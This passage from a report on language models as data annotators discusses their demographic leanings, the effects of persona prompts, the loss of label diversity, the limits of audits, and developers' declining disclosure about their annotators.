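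The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Brown and colleagues found that disagreement among people was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model matched an annotator, followed by the choice of model and then the prompt. Alipour and colleagues' estimates similarly imply that a model matching 60% of labels on a typical text would match only about 21% on a text two standard deviations more divisive. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because no single answer can match everyone when people disagree.

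But a divisive text lowers a model's agreement with every group, so divisiveness does not explain why the model is closer to one group than another. A lean of two or three percentage points is too small to predict how a model will label the donkey message, but it could shift the average over a million messages, because more labels from the same model would not cancel it. Brown and colleagues are right that the lean is small, but a client who measures attitudes across a population may still need to correct for it.

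*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent misalignment between four small open models and men under 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers ranked annotators by similarity to each model and calculated the share of each group that fell in the closest quarter. The expected share would be 25% if similarity were unrelated to group. When they built the models' profiles from three other datasets, the share for these men was about 21.5%. With 169 men in the group, the standard error is about 3.3 points, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance. When the researchers profiled the models on the comments the men had labelled, the share ranged from 13% to 27%, depending on the model.

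### Asking a model to answer as somebody else

Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as someone from another group, which a client might try in order to correct a lean towards white graduates, often widened the gap from that group's ratings. The instruction-tuned models they tested moved further from Black annotators' ratings when told to answer as a Black person, especially on offensiveness.

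The models exaggerated real differences between groups and produced others that did not exist. The table shows how far each group's average offensiveness rating was from everyone's average, and how far the profile shifted the models' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Profile | Real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
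| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |

Profiles improved the match on politeness, but mostly because the models had been underestimating everyone's politeness ratings and the profiles tended to raise those estimates.

Irrelevant details can also change a model's labels. When Schäfer and colleagues gave models a star sign, house number and favourite colour, some of the changes were larger than those from demographic profiles, though they followed no consistent pattern. A client who tries demographic profiles should therefore also test meaningless ones as a control.

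### Whether automated labelling narrows the range of views

Instruction-tuned models put much more of their probability on one answer than the versions trained only to predict text. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how evenly each model spread its probability over five options, from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (an even spread). The average was 0.92 for the text-prediction versions and 0.27 for the tuned ones. A model that gives one option 84% and another 16% would score 0.27.

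This narrowing is not necessarily harmful. The tuned models' answers were closer to people's labels, and a nearly even spread may only mean a model has not understood the task. A better reason for concern is that models overestimate how much people agree, as Wang and colleagues found in the offensiveness experiments described earlier.

A client could lose more variety by using the same model for every item. In a project with 500 annotators and one label per item, each person's habits affect only a small part of the data, and different people's habits partly cancel each other out, whereas a single model's tendencies affect all of the data. Asking the model five times would add little variety, since Reiter and colleagues found that models usually give the same answer when the request stays the same.

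Clients can keep some information about disagreement by saving the model's probabilities. Lai and colleagues found that models were generally less certain about texts that divided people. But when models chose a label that no annotator had chosen, the larger ones were more confident than the smaller ones. Such labels aren't always mistakes, because with only five or six annotators per text, a reasonable answer may be missing by chance.

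These results make it likely that replacing many annotators with one model narrows the range of views in a dataset, but they don't establish that a model trained on that data will reproduce a narrower range. A direct test would train one copy of a model on labels from people and another on labels from a language model, then compare how well each predicts the answers of different groups. The test should also include a copy trained on people's majority votes, because a client who already discards minority labels has less variety to lose.

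### What an audit cannot trace

Suppose an audit finds that a chatbot judges insults the way young graduates in California do. The chatbot could have learned this from the text it was first trained on, another model's outputs, a rule written by the developer, or the people who rated its answers.

Comparing a model before and after instruction tuning helps show which stage of training produced its leanings. Occhipinti and colleagues could make this comparison for 11 pairs of open models. The gap between white and Black annotators was already present before tuning and was about half as large afterward, so it probably began with the pretraining text. The untuned models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most of the tuned ones were closest to the youngest. But tuning combines human ratings, written rules and examples from other models, so this comparison cannot isolate the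 annotators' influence.

The causes can also overlap. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that automated quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American language from pretraining data. Some toxicity filters are trained on human labels, so annotators may influence a chat model before anyone rates its answers. The same paper cites a finding that reward models were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American language, often scoring them too low.

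An audit can also miss a bias if its prompts name the group concerned. *Dialect vs Demographics* describes research in which models trained on human feedback described African Americans positively when a prompt named the race, but made negative associations when only the dialect suggested it.

Developers could publish information that would help to separate the causes.

| Information | What it would help to show |
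|---|---|
| How the developer filtered its pretraining text | Whether some groups' language was scarce from the start |
| Results of the same audit after each stage of training | When the skew appeared |
| Instructions to annotators and other written rules | Whether annotators were applying the developer's view |
| How many people rated answers, how the developer recruited them, and how many labels each supplied | Whether a few similar people had most of the influence |
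| Individual labels under anonymous numbers | Whether merging the labels removed a minority's view |

Even with all of this, the developer would have to retrain the model on ratings from a different pool of annotators, keeping everything else the same, to prove that the annotators caused a skew. The training experiments described earlier did this with small models.

### What developers disclose about annotators

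Developers used to publish more about their annotators. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI said it had hired about 40 contractors and gave the gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education of the 19 who answered a survey. Santurkar and colleagues could compare their results with the contractors' demographics only because OpenAI had disclosed them.

A 2025 analysis by Chalkidis, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that after 2022 the developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their annotators were or how they trained those annotators.

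There are partial exceptions. HelpSteer2 originally included only average scores, but its creators later added each annotator's ratings, as Xu and colleagues note. OpenAI described the participants in its collective alignment exercise, but they were not the people who produce its regular training data. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a short section on crowd workers that covers fair pay and working conditions, but not the workers' backgrounds.

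OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and Anthropic its constitution, so written rules are now easier to examine than the people who apply them. A company can protect annotators' privacy by not publishing individual profiles and still report how many annotators it used, which countries they worked in and what share of the labels came from the busiest tenth. As AI systems take over more of the rating, developers would also need to disclose which model they used and what instructions it received.
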